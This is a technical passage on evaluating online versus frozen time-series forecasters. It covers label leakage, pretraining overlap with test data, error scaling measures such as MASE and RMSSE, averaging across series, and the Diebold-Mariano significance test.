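Zhao and Shen attribute the gap between the rules to concept drift, since the delayed rule trains on older data. Drift probably explains some of it, but the leaky rule would score better even on a series whose distribution never changes. For example, if the series is pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, the best possible expected squared error without leakage is 1. Suppose a model forecasts the same level for all four steps, and each update sets that level to the average of the four values in the latest training example. Under the delayed rule, all four values are in the past, and the expected squared error is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Under the leaky rule, three of the four are among the values the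 model has to forecast. Its expected squared error is 0.75 on those three and 1.25 on the fourth, which averages to 0.875. The delayed rule's error is therefore 43% higher without any drift, and the leaky rule's error is below the best possible without leakage.

When H = 1, t−H equals t−1, so the two rules are identical. The label Y(t−1) is then the single value y(t), which has already arrived. One-step scores from the older tests therefore don't have this leak, even where the H = 24 scores in the same table do.

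### Updated against frozen, without the leak

Lau and colleagues are among the few to report one-step results. They compared seven neural and linear forecasters, each both frozen after training and updated by DSOF, on six datasets with five random starts. They used the first 20% of each dataset for training and the last 75% for testing. One step ahead, the DSOF version had the lower error in 39 of 42 comparisons. Two were equal to three decimals, and in the remaining one, on the electricity data, the frozen iTransformer (another transformer network) had the lower error.

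This count overstates the benefit of updating, because some of the frozen networks were very bad. On the electricity data, a frozen FSNet had an error of about 380, while the frozen iTransformer had 1.976. Comparing the best frozen forecaster with the best updated one is more informative.

| Dataset | Lowest error, frozen | Lowest error, DSOF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.976 (iTransformer) | 2.065 (DLinear) | +5% |
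| ETTh2 | 0.470 (DLinear) | 0.365 (DLinear) | −22% |
| ETTm1 | 0.112 (DLinear) | 0.096 (OneNet) | −14% |
| Exchange rates | 0.009 (DLinear) | 0.009 (DLinear, OneNet) | 0% |
| Traffic | 0.243 (iTransformer) | 0.228 (FSNet) | −6% |
| Weather | 0.357 (DLinear) | 0.296 (OneNet) | −17% |

Each entry is the lowest of seven scores on the test data, so a difference of a few percent could be luck. DSOF also adds a small second network that corrects the first, so the updated forecaster is a slightly different model. This hardly matters for DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, because updating it without the second network lowered its one-step error from 2.842 to 2.066 on the electricity data and from 0.470 to 0.365 on ETTh2.

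Updating can also make forecasts much worse. When Lau and colleagues took one plain gradient step after each new value, the one-step error on the traffic data reached about 10¹⁵ for DLinear and about 10¹⁸ for FSNet. The most likely cause is a learning rate too large for the data, since label delay cannot be the cause at one step. A frozen model's parameters cannot diverge like this, and a single such failure dominates a cumulative score for the rest of the test.

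The other leak-free tests use longer horizons. In Zhao and Shen's experiments, plain gradient steps with delayed labels beat the frozen model in 42 of 45 cases. The gain was largest where the frozen model was least accurate. Updating cut a convolutional network's error on the electricity data at H = 24 from 57.8 to 6.3. For PatchTST and iTransformer on the electricity and traffic data, updating never lowered the error by more than about 4%. Zhao and Shen's own method, Proceed, estimates how far the current inputs have drifted from the latest complete example and rescales the parameters before forecasting. It reduced the frozen models' error by 21.9% on average.

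Li, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Unmix Drift*, a paper released in November 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, reran this comparison with the same frozen scores and a refinement of Proceed. Their method beat the frozen model in all 45 cases. DSOF did so in only 18, and with PatchTST in 2 of 15. The DSOF results conflict with those of Lau and colleagues, partly because the frozen baselines differ. At H = 24 on the electricity data, the frozen PatchTST had an error of about 17 in the DSOF paper and 4.2 in Zhao and Shen's. DSOF's error of 5.2 is much lower than the first figure but higher than the second.

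Similar doubts apply to *Act Now* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which forecasts mobile network traffic and reports that many online methods stop working properly once the leak is gone. For one Chinese city at a horizon of 24, the frozen model had an error of 3.054, FSNet had 10.385, and three other online methods improved on the frozen model by 3% or less. The paper's own method, Lade, had an error of 2.547. For Lade on data from Milan, however, one table gives the frozen error as 2.330 and another gives it as 1.841, so the gain from updating is either 23% or 2%.

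Most of these experiments train on a small part of the data and test on a long one, which favours the updated models, as the theory of updating predicts. Zhao and Shen also let the updated models keep learning through the 5% of data between training and test, which the frozen models never train on. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment*, call a split with such a long test part unrealistic, because someone running a forecaster for nearly two years would probably retrain it. They trained on 60% of each series and tested on the last 30%. At horizons of 12 to 48, their method's errors were 1% to 13% lower than the frozen models', depending on the dataset.

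*FreshCast* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used conventional splits, with most of the data for training, and found even smaller gains. Six updating methods, including Proceed, changed the error of a frozen iTransformer by between −5.8% and +1.9% on average, at horizons of 96 to 720. In a separate test on two other forecasters, retraining all parameters daily on the last 14 days of data lowered the error by 0.1%. These papers also differ in their datasets and methods, so the split is only one possible reason for the smaller gains.

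He et al. trained every method only on examples whose target values had all been observed. They also switched off any steps that overwrite forecasts already issued, but did not name the methods that contain such steps. Overwriting also leaks information. If a model issues a four-step forecast at time 10 and rewrites it at time 12, the new version contains information from y(11) and y(12), but a careless test would still score it as a four-step forecast. With one-step-ahead forecasts, no observation arrives between the forecast and its target value, so there is no new information to rewrite the forecast with.

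### Leaks that remain one step ahead

A one-step test can still leak future information through its data or the way they are prepared. Scaling is probably the most common case. Suppose an analyst standardises a series with the mean of all its values, including the test part. The series stays near 0 in training and jumps to 10 for a test of the same length. A frozen model forecasts halfway between the last value and the mean. With the training mean of 0, its forecast after the jump is 5 and its squared error is 25. With the mean of the whole series, which is 5, its forecast is 7.5 and its squared error is 6.25. The error falls only because the second mean includes values from the test. An updated model with a running mean would learn the new level anyway, so this leak mostly benefits the frozen model and hides part of the error caused by freezing it.

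Tuning on the test stream has the opposite effect and favors the updated model. An analyst who tries ten learning rates on the test and reports the lowest final score benefits from luck, as with refitting schedules. If all ten are equally good and their scores differ only by independent luck, with a standard deviation of 2%, the lowest will be about 3% below the true error on average. A frozen model has no online learning rate, so it does not benefit in this way. A bias of 3% is as large as some of the published gains from updating. Li and colleagues avoid it by tuning each learning rate on the validation stream, the data just before the test, and then making a single pass through the test with all settings fixed. For their daily retraining, He and colleagues chose among six settings on validation data and did not update if updating had not helped there, which happened in 74 of 168 cases.

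Revised data are a problem mainly in economics. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of a figure such as national output and correct it later, sometimes several times. A test on today's database gives the forecaster the corrected figures, although only the first estimates existed at the time. Suppose a series follows y(t) = 0.8·y(t−1) + noise, where the noise has variance 1, and first estimates differ from the final figures by an independent error with variance 0.2. A test on final figures gives a one-step mean squared error of 1.00. A forecaster who had only the first estimate as input would have had an error of 1 + 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 1.13. Frozen and updated models both benefit from the corrected inputs, but an updated model also trains on corrected values during the test, so it gains slightly more. The remedy is to keep every version of the data with its publication date. The Federal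 Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains such a data set for the United States economy.

One-step tests assume that each value arrives before the next forecast is due. If y(t−1) has not arrived when the forecast of y(t) is due, the forecaster has to work from y(t−2), making this a two-step forecast. In the same autoregression, the mean squared error rises from 1.00 to 1.64 if values arrive one step late and to 2.05 if they are two steps late. A database rarely shows the delay because it files each value under the time it describes, not the time it arrived. A test that replays the values in order of arrival would include the delay.

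Delayed inputs hurt forecasts much more than delayed parameter updates. For the slowly drifting level in the earlier examples, whose movements had a variance of 0.0003 per step, refitting one step later adds only 0.0003 to the expected squared error. Late reports therefore increase the error of a frozen model and an updated one by about the same amount, unless the parameters change very fast.

### Pretraining on the test period

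Pretrained forecasters, also known as time series foundation models, are large networks that learn from many series and then forecast new ones without further training. The training collection may include the test data. If it does, the model has already trained on the values it is being tested on, even if the user freezes it and runs the test in the correct time order.

He and colleagues note that the pretraining data of one such model, Chronos-Bolt, may have included the electricity dataset. Their results give a rough idea of how much that could matter. The table compares the error of Chronos-Bolt, which was not trained specifically on any of these tasks, with the median error of five forecasters that were. The input was the latest 512 values for Chronos-Bolt and the latest 336 for the others, and the errors are averages over horizons of 96 to 720.

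| Dataset | Chronos-Bolt | Median of five trained forecasters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.448 | 0.430 | +4% |
| ETTh2 | 0.367 | 0.374 | −2% |
| ETTm1 | 0.421 | 0.362 | +16% |
| ETTm2 | 0.291 | 0.270 | +8% |
| Weather | 0.263 | 0.234 | +12% |
| Traffic | 0.435 | 0.410 | +6% |
| Electricity | 0.159 | 0.163 | −2% |

Chronos-Bolt's error averaged 7% above the median on the six other datasets but was 2% below it on the electricity data. If leakage caused the whole difference, it lowered the error by about 10%. Chance or the regular daily pattern of electricity use could explain the difference just as well, since Chronos-Bolt was also 2% below the median on ETTh2, where He and colleagues do not suspect any overlap.

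By contrast, Sundial had the highest error of the five pretrained models tested on the traffic dataset in *Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), although its pretraining data may have included that dataset. Its error was 0.256, against 0.222 to 0.246 for the others. Overlap with the test data does not guarantee a good score. Nobody can tell from scores alone whether a model was trained on the test data, so a comparison is only safe if the developers publish what they trained on and when the data end.

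Information can leak even if the test series is removed from the pretraining data. A model trained on other series from 2020 has been fitted to data that reflect the pandemic's effect on electricity demand, which would give it an advantage in a test on a new electricity series from that year. To prevent this, every pretraining series has to end before the test begins.

### Fixed weights that follow recent data

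Pretrained models also make the distinction between frozen and updated harder to draw. Their weights are fixed, so they count as offline, but they read several hundred recent values before each forecast. During pretraining, a network can learn to estimate the level, trend or seasonal pattern of whatever series it is given. A frozen network that had learned to average its latest 100 inputs would issue the same forecasts as a model refitted at every step on a rolling window of 100. On the series with the drifting level, its extra error would be 0.02, compared with 0.17 for a model that stored one average in its parameters and was then frozen.

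Huang and colleagues found a case where most of the benefit of adapting came through inputs rather than parameter updates. They attached a small network to iTransformer that corrects its internal features. The network's inputs include the gradient of the loss on recent forecasts, which carries information about the model's recent errors. On PEMS04, a road traffic dataset, the error was 0.1397 for the original model, 0.1192 when they kept training the added network during the test, and 0.1196 when they fixed every parameter. On ETTm1, the fixed version achieved 57% of the improvement that the updated version did. Both versions had three extra rounds of training before the test, which may account for some of the improvement.

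FreshCast, He and colleagues' method, keeps the forecaster's parameters fixed and stores new observations in a growing memory. It finds past stretches that resemble the present, forecasts from what followed them, and blends the result with the frozen model's forecast. This lowered iTransformer's error by 12.6%, but only by 0.7% when the researchers stopped adding to the memory at the end of training. Both versions are offline by the rule used here, even though almost all of the first version's gain depends on data from the test period.

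Dai and colleagues combined the regimes in a different way. They kept the five pretrained models frozen and trained a small linear corrector during the test, using only forecasts whose true values had all arrived. The corrector predicts the model's error from the recent values and the forecast itself, and a second component gives it more weight when it has recently done well. Averaged over horizons of 30, 96 and 336, the method lowered mean squared error by 6.3%. The error fell in 90% of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, and the largest increase was 3.3%. A corrector given only past errors made the forecasts slightly worse on average. None of these horizons is short, so a natural next test would be to run the same experiment one step ahead, where the corrector would get each label after a single step.

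The labels "frozen" and "online" don't fully describe these designs. A report should list which parameters change during the test, how many past values each forecast can use, and whether any stored data keep growing. If the forecaster is a commercial service, even the first item is uncertain, because the provider could retrain the model between two forecasts without the user noticing.

### Live tests

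Live benchmarks such as TS-Arena and LiveHouse-TS collect forecasts before the true values exist and score them when the values arrive. Entrants therefore cannot use those values to train a model, compute scaling constants or choose a learning rate. They also have to forecast from first estimates, before revisions and late reports arrive.

The organisers must still decide whether to score against the first published value or a later correction. Developers can watch the scores and enter an adjusted model, which is a slower form of tuning on the test stream. Models that enter at different dates are scored on different data, so they can be compared fairly only over the period they share.

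Live tests are also slow. A daily series yields 365 one-step errors a year, and their mean square has a standard deviation of about 7% of its value, by the same arithmetic as for a sliding window. For an hourly series, the figure is 1.5% after a year.

Nobody can tell from a model's forecasts alone whether it was frozen or updated. To compare the two, organisers would have to run the models themselves or enter each one twice, once with its weights fixed on a registered date and once with a declared refitting schedule.

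## Units, series length and averaging over many series

To test whether updating helps in general, researchers run frozen and updated models on many series and combine the scores. CumMSE is hard to combine because it is in the squared units of each series. The choice of units doesn't affect how the models rank on a single series, but it can determine their ranking on an average over several.

### Two series, two winners

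Suppose A is a frozen model and B an updated one. The table gives their mean squared errors on two series, followed by the same errors divided by those of the naive forecast.

| Forecaster | MSE, series 1 | MSE, series 2 | Mean MSE | Ratio to naive, series 1 | Ratio to naive, series 2 | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 50.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 110 | 0.5 | 55.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
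| Naive | 200 | 2.0 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A has the lower plain mean because more than 99% of each model's mean comes from series 1, where B's error is 10% higher than A's. B does better on the mean ratio because its error on series 2 is half of A's.

Changing the units of one series can reverse the ranking by plain mean. If series 2 is a length, converting it from centimetres to millimetres makes its squared errors 100 times larger. The means are then 100 for A and 80 for B, although the forecasts are the same apart from the change of units.

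The plain mean can still be the right score. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a business may have good reason to care more about its larger series. If both series are in dollars and the cost of an error grows with its square, the plain mean measures that cost. But squaring gives a series with ten times the scale about a hundred times the weight.

### Standardising with training statistics

The most common way to put series on the same scale is to standardise each one with its training mean and standard deviation before scoring. This divides every squared error by the variance of that series' training data. Dai and colleagues divided all errors on a dataset by one constant, and note that this does not change the percentage improvement of one model over another.

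Papers on long-horizon forecasting usually report standardised errors, whose size is hard to interpret. *Dualformer* (2026), which presents a neural forecaster, warns that they can look deceptively low. For example, if a training series climbs from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 10, a naive forecast that repeats the last value is always 10 too low, so its mean squared error is 100. Dividing by the variance of the series, about 85,000, gives a standardised error of 0.0012, which looks excellent for such a simple forecast.

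Training statistics also become outdated under drift. Suppose ten series each have a standardised squared error of 0.5, and the fluctuations in one series then grow tenfold. Its error rises to about 50 and the mean over all ten rises to 5.45, with that series contributing 92% of the total. Recomputing the statistics with test data included would correct the scale, but it would leak future information into the forecasts if the model also used those statistics.

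### Running standardisation

A running mean and standard deviation, like those in the online tests of Aydin and colleagues, follow the drift without using future values. But if the analyst scores the errors on this scale, the divisor changes from step to step, which can change the forecasters' ranking even within one series.

Suppose the running variance is 1 for 100 steps and 100 for the next 100 steps.

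| Forecaster | Squared error, steps 1–100 | Squared error, steps 101–200 | Mean, original units | Mean, running scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 30.25 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.8 | 50 | 25.40 | 0.65 |

B has the lower CumMSE in the original units and the higher one on the running scale.

A jump in the level of the series also distorts the scale. If a series with variance 1 jumps by 10, the variance over all past values rises to 26 by the time half of them lie after the jump. A squared error of 1 then counts as 0.04. Frozen and updated models often differ most in their errors after a jump, and this scale gives those errors very little weight.

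It is safer to let the model use running standardisation internally, convert its forecasts back to the original units, and divide the errors by one fixed constant for each series. Every model in a table needs this conversion, or the scores end up on different scales, as they probably did in the Elevators column.

### MASE and RMSSE

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a constant based on the naive forecast. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's mean absolute error by the mean absolute error of one-step naive forecasts on the training data. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does the same with squared errors and then takes the square root:

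MASE = mean |e(t)| / mean |y(s) − y(s−1)|

RMSSE = √[ mean e(t)² / mean (y(s) − y(s−1))² ].

The numerators average over the test steps t and the denominators over the training steps s. In the example at the start, the training values were 2, 2, 0 and 4, so the changes were 0, −2 and 4. Their mean absolute value is 2 and their mean square is 6.67. The first forecast missed by 1, so its MASE is 0.5 and its RMSSE is 0.39.

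RMSSE is the square root of CumMSE divided by a constant, so both rank models on a single series in the same order. For seasonal data, analysts usually replace the previous value in the denominator with the value one season earlier.

Hyndman and Koehler wanted a measure of forecast accuracy that works on ordinary data. They tested existing measures on a series from a forecasting competition, the monthly returns of Disney shares, and the monthly sales of a lubricant. Percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast at each step were infinite or undefined at some points in these series, because the data contained zeros or repeated values. Of the measures they compared, only MASE worked on all three series.

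MASE can still become extremely large when a series barely changes in the training data, because its denominator is then close to zero. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared thirteen forecasters on data published after the release of the newest model. One of its 47 electricity series was the hydroelectric output of a Danish area that has no hydroelectric power. This nearly constant series raised two neural models' mean MASE for the whole group to around a million, so they must have scored tens of millions on it alone. The models' average ranks led to the same conclusions with and without the series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi now drop any series with fewer than three distinct values in its input window.

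Adding a small constant to the denominator only hides the problem. With a constant of 0.000001, an error of 1 on a flat series scores a million, so the analyst's choice of constant determines the result. *Hopformer* (2026), a paper on another neural forecaster, leaves MASE undefined when the denominator is zero. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) does the same with a different ratio score when its denominator falls below a fixed threshold. Readers can see that a score is undefined, but the analyst must exclude the same series for every model.

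Short training series make the denominator noisy. The simulation study *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) used monthly data with a yearly season, so 24 training values leave only 12 differences for the denominator. On one type of simulated series, the denominator's standard deviation was 33% of its mean with 24 training values and 9% with 200. This noise biases the average score upwards, because a denominator that is too small raises a score more than one that is equally too large lowers it. A standard deviation of 33% of the mean inflates the average by roughly 11%. All models on a series share the denominator, so the noise affects ratios between models much less.

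Drift also makes MASE harder to interpret, because the training data used for scaling may no longer represent the test data. If a naive forecast has a mean absolute error of 1 in training and 3 in the test, a model with a mean absolute error of 2 in the test has a MASE of 2, even though its test error is a third lower than the naive forecast's.

### When the denominators do not match

Some researchers use the name MASE for a different ratio. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) computes the denominator from changes within the forecast window instead of the training data. In the example just given, that would turn a MASE of 2 into 0.67. Both versions are usable, but their scores are not comparable.

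A mismatch within one study can reverse its findings. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) forecast the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of a marketplace for technical field work. For each customer, their company scores the candidate methods on earlier periods and averages the forecasts of the best three. Islam and Mohammed compared this approach with always using the company's standard method, which repeats last year's value with an adjustment for recent growth.

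Their first analysis found that the rule was much worse than the standard method. They had mistakenly divided the rule's root mean squared error by the mean absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast. For the other methods, they had divided by the seasonal naive forecast's root mean squared error, as RMSSE requires. The mean absolute error is never larger than the root mean squared error of the same forecasts, so the mistake inflated only the rule's score. After the correction, the rule had an RMSSE of 0.724 and the standard method 0.946.

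Closing that gap takes an inflation of about 31%. For normally distributed errors, the root mean squared error is only 25% larger than the mean absolute error, but the difference grows when a few errors are very large, as they are for customers with irregular spending. The wrong scores did not look absurd, which Islam and Mohammed give as a reason to report two measures instead of one.

### Ratios to a naive forecast

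The ratios in the first example divide a model's mean squared error by that of the naive forecast on the same test steps. In a one-step test this is a direct comparison, and a ratio above 1 means repeating the last value would have worked better. The ratio is also less distorted by drift than MASE, because the naive forecast's error also grows when the series becomes more volatile.

The same ratio can represent very different levels of skill. On a random walk, no forecaster can expect a ratio below 1, while on pure noise around a constant level, a perfect model has a ratio of 0.5. Dividing by the variance of the series instead, as Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did in some comparisons in *Beyond Model Ranking*, reverses this pattern. A perfect model of pure noise scores 1, and the naive forecast of a long random walk scores close to 0. Feng and colleagues argue that mean squared error mixes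 a model's skill with the difficulty of the series, and found that this difficulty changes over time. Neither divisor fully separates skill from difficulty.

Averaging ratios also introduces bias. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, consider a method whose error is half the benchmark's on one series and twice the benchmark's on another. The mean ratio is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse. Swapping the method and the benchmark also gives 1.25, so each looks worse than the other. The same bias affects MASE, which is an average of ratios.

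The geometric mean removes the contradiction. It is the nth root of the product of n ratios, which here is √(0.5 × 2) = 1. It also gives the same ranking whichever benchmark the analyst divides by. In the first example, the geometric mean ratio is 0.50 for A and 0.37 for B. If the benchmark's errors were 200 and 20 instead of 200 and 2, the ordinary mean ratio would be lower for A (0.275) than for B (0.288), but B's geometric mean would still be 26% below A's. An analyst comparing only a frozen model with its updated version can leave out the naive forecast and take the geometric mean of updated error divided by frozen error.

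The geometric mean also has limits. A single ratio of zero makes it zero, and it can hide large failures. If a model's error is a tenth of the benchmark's on one series and five times the benchmark's on another, the geometric mean is 0.71, which suggests a 29% improvement. But if the benchmark's errors on the two series are equal, the model's total error is 2.55 times the benchmark's.

Taking geometric means of single-step errors is riskier still. Davydenko and Fildes compare two forecasters with the same expected squared error, one with normally distributed errors and the other with mostly small errors and occasional very large ones. The geometric mean of the relative errors is 0.69 in favour of the second. It is better to calculate each model's mean error on each series first, then take the geometric mean over series. Davydenko and Fildes recommend doing this with absolute errors.

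### How fev-bench combines its scores

In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) take the arithmetic mean of a model's MASE over all the series in each task and divide it by the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast. They limit this ratio to between 0.01 and 100, take its geometric mean over the tasks, and subtract the result from 1 to get a skill score. A skill score of 0.3 means that the model's error is 30% lower than the baseline's on average. The benchmark *It's TIME* (2026) also takes geometric means of ratios to the seasonal naive forecast.

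Errors within a task are combined with an ordinary mean, so one flat series could still dominate the task's score. Shchur and colleagues checked that this does not happen in their tasks. A model that crashes on a task receives the baseline's error, so a model that would have done worse than the baseline scores better by crashing.

They also report a win rate, the probability that a model has a lower error than a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task. The win rate ignores the size of the differences in error and changes when new models are added to the benchmark.

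### Series of different lengths

Dividing by the number of steps makes the scores of long and short series look comparable, but a model that learns from scratch makes most of its extra error early. Averaged over T steps, this extra error is about k·ln(T)/T per step for k parameters and noise of variance 1. The table compares this, for k = 5, with a frozen model whose extra error is 0.10 at every step, whatever the length of the test.

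| Steps | Extra error per step, learning from scratch | Extra error per step, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 2,357 | 0.016 | 0.10 |

The frozen model is better on series of up to about 280 steps and worse on longer ones. In the M4 competition, yearly series had an average of 31 training values and daily series 2,357. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz, 2026) gives averages of 100 for quarterly series and 2,371 for daily ones, including the test values. A researcher could therefore find that learning from scratch fails on yearly data and works on daily data, even with identical models and noise. The approximation also understates the extra error from learning on very short series, so the true gap at 31 steps is wider.

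The result on a mixed collection depends on the order of averaging. Take one series of each length.

| Model | CumMSE, 31 steps | CumMSE, 2,357 steps | Mean over the two series | Mean over all 2,388 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 1.55 | 1.016 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| Frozen | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Averaging the two series' scores favours the frozen model, while pooling all the steps favours the learner. The average over series estimates the loss on a randomly chosen series, which matters to a shop that keeps introducing new products. The pooled average estimates the loss on a randomly chosen step, which matters more to someone who forecasts the same few series for years.

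Averaging over series first gives short and long series equal weight, although the scores of short series are much noisier. For independent, normally distributed errors, the standard deviation of the score is about 25% of its value over 31 steps and 3% over 2,357.

The formula for MASE does not specify the order in which to average scaled errors. Davydenko and Fildes show that averaging them all at once is the same as weighting each series by its number of forecasts. *Hopformer* states the full order, averaging over the steps of each forecast, then over series, then over forecast origins, and then over repeated training runs. If every series has the same number of valid forecasts, the order makes no difference to an ordinary mean.

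### Adding up the series before forecasting

An analyst can also add the series together and forecast the total. Islam and Mohammed found that this choice mattered more than any difference between methods. Their company's standard method ranked second of nineteen on the total for the whole marketplace, but seventeenth on individual customers, with the same methods and forecast dates.

The total is much easier to forecast than individual customers' spending because increases for some customers cancel decreases for others. In a typical month, the total changed by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending changed by 32%. Last year's value predicts a smooth total well but an erratic customer's spending poorly.

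Islam and Mohammed checked whether the dollar weighting in the total explained the reversal. Weighting customers by monthly volume in the full comparison of 25 methods moved the standard method only from twenty-third place to twentieth. They then repeated the test with a similar baseline and six other simple methods on Walmart sales from the M5 competition. The baseline ranked first of seven on the company total and last on individual products in individual stores. Updating a model could produce a similar reversal, since a learning model may forecast a smooth total well but fit noise in its parts, though their experiments did not compare frozen and updated versions of one model.

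### A few large errors

Squared loss can depend almost entirely on a few steps. Suppose forecaster A misses by 1 on 99 steps and by 20 on the other, while B misses by 2 on all 100.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.99 | 1.19 | 1 |
| B | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2 |

One step accounts for 80% of A's total squared error, and because of that step B has the lower total. A has the lower absolute error and the lower median error. B is the better forecaster if errors of 20 cause a blackout, but the squared error is misleading if the value on that step was a faulty sensor reading.

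The median is the most resistant to outliers, but it can hide serious failures. It would not change if A missed by 1,000 on 40 of the 100 steps. Capping or removing the largest errors before averaging is no safer, because the errors are skewed and, as Davydenko and Fildes point out, trimming them biases the result.

Ranking the models on each series and averaging their ranks discards the size of the errors. In the first example, A and B each win one series, so both have an average rank of 1.5. Suppose we add model C, with errors of 105 on series 1 and 1.5 on series 2. A's ranks are now 1 and 2, and B's are 3 and 1, so A's average stays at 1.5 while B's rises to 2. A is now ahead of B, though neither model has changed. Hyndman and Koehler left ranks out of their comparison partly because they depend on the number of methods.

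The choice of summary changed the winner in Islam and Mohammed's results for individual customers.

| Summary over customers | Best of 25 methods | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean RMSSE | DeepAR | 0.806 |
| Median RMSSE | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.519 |
| Mean MASE | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.926 |
| Mean rank | IMAPA | 10.33 |

DeepAR is a neural network trained on all customers at once, TimesFM is a pretrained forecaster, and IMAPA is a simple method for irregular demand. The margins are small, and DeepAR's mean is not quite comparable with the others because DeepAR needs more history than some customers have. Islam and Mohammed could score it on only 10,341 of the 11,516 combinations of customer and forecast date.

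### How well squared and absolute error agree

*QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,290 series of traffic in applications run by the payment company Alipay, and ranked them on every series by both mean squared and mean absolute error. The two overall orders had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 (1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones). The model with the lowest absolute error also had the lowest squared error in 54% of cases.

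| Model | Place by absolute error | Place by squared error |
|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | 2 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3 | 6 |
| PatchTST | 4 | 2 |
| TiRex | 5 | 7 |
| iTransformer | 6 | 3 |
| TSMixer | 7 | 4 |
| DLinear | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | 9 | 9 |
| Seasonal naive | 10 | 10 |

Xue and colleagues' conclusion that their findings do not depend on the measure holds for the winner and the three weakest models, but not for the six in between. The two measures put those six in nearly unrelated orders (correlation −0.26), including opposite rankings of Chronos-2 and PatchTST.

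Only the three pretrained models lost places under squared error. Xue and colleagues attribute the changes to squared error's greater sensitivity to large errors. Training may also contribute, because a model trained on absolute error is optimised for a different target from one trained on squared error. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that score every model by absolute error but train only their own model on it.

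Averages and ranks can also disagree under a single measure. On series with a strong trend, weak seasonality and little regularity, exponential smoothing had a lower mean absolute error than CrossFormer (0.390 against 0.600) but a much worse average rank (8.87 out of ten against 2.64). CrossFormer was usually much better, but a small number of very bad forecasts must have raised its average error. Xue and colleagues list CrossFormer as the best model on these series by mean absolute error, although their results show lower errors for exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast. Mean squared errors on these series ranged from 565 to 1,208, even though every model's mean absolute error was below 1.

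### When squared error is the right loss

Squared error is the right choice for someone who wants to forecast the mean, because the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the mean given the available information. The forecast that minimises expected absolute error is the median. The mean and median are equal for symmetric distributions but can be far apart for skewed ones.

Suppose a shop sells nothing on 60% of days and 10 units on the other 40%. Its mean daily sales are 4 units and its median is 0.

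| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the mean) | 24 | 4.8 |
| 0 (the median) | 40 | 4.0 |

Absolute error favours a forecast of zero every day. With that forecast, the shop would expect to sell nothing over 100 days, when it will sell about 400 units. Means add up across days and products, but medians generally do not, so squared error suits forecasts that feed into budgets or total stock. MASE has the same problem as absolute error, while RMSSE, like squared error, favours the mean.

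Mean absolute percentage error can favour a forecast below both the mean and the median. Davydenko and Fildes cite a calculation for outcomes spread evenly between 10 and 50, in which a forecast of 22 scores better on this measure than a forecast of 30, which is both the mean and the median. The M4 test by Aydin and Kozat used this measure, so it gave an advantage to models that forecast too low.

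Updating a model can unintentionally change its target. If a model is trained on squared error but updated during the test to minimise absolute error, its forecasts on skewed data will move from the mean towards the median. Its CumMSE can then rise while its mean absolute error falls. Using the same loss for training, updating and scoring avoids this mismatch.

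## Testing whether one forecaster is better

Whatever the loss and the scale, a lower average error can be luck. A significance test estimates how often two equally accurate forecasters would end up at least as far apart as the two in the comparison. Most of these tests start from the loss differential, which is one forecaster's loss minus the other's at the same time step:

d(t) = loss of A at step t − loss of B at step t.

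A positive d(t) means that B did better at that step. With squared loss, the mean of d(t) up to any step is A's CumMSE minus B's, so testing the mean differential tests the gap between the two CumMSE curves.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, introduced what became the standard test. Its null hypothesis (the claim that the test may reject) is that the expected value of d(t) is zero. The calculation has four steps:

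1. Average d(t) over the n test steps to get the mean difference D.
2. Estimate the autocovariances of d(t). The autocovariance γ(j) measures how strongly values j steps apart move together, and γ(0) is the ordinary variance.
3. Combine them into the long-run variance, V = γ(0) + 2·[γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(L)], where L is the longest lag included.
4. Compute z = D / √(V/n), and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

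Suppose the mean difference D is 0.05 and V is 4. After 1,000 steps, the standard error √(V/n) is 0.063 and z is 0.79. Two equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least this much about 43% of the time. After 10,000 steps, the standard error is 0.02 and z is 2.5, and equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least this much about 1% of the time. If D and V stay the same, z passes 1.96 after about 6,150 steps.

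The autocovariances matter because successive differences in loss are often positively correlated. Suppose d(t) has an ordinary variance of 1.33, and its correlation with earlier values is 0.5 at one step back and halves with each further step. The long-run variance is then 4, three times the ordinary variance. An analyst who used 1.33 would report a significant difference after about 2,050 steps instead of 6,150.

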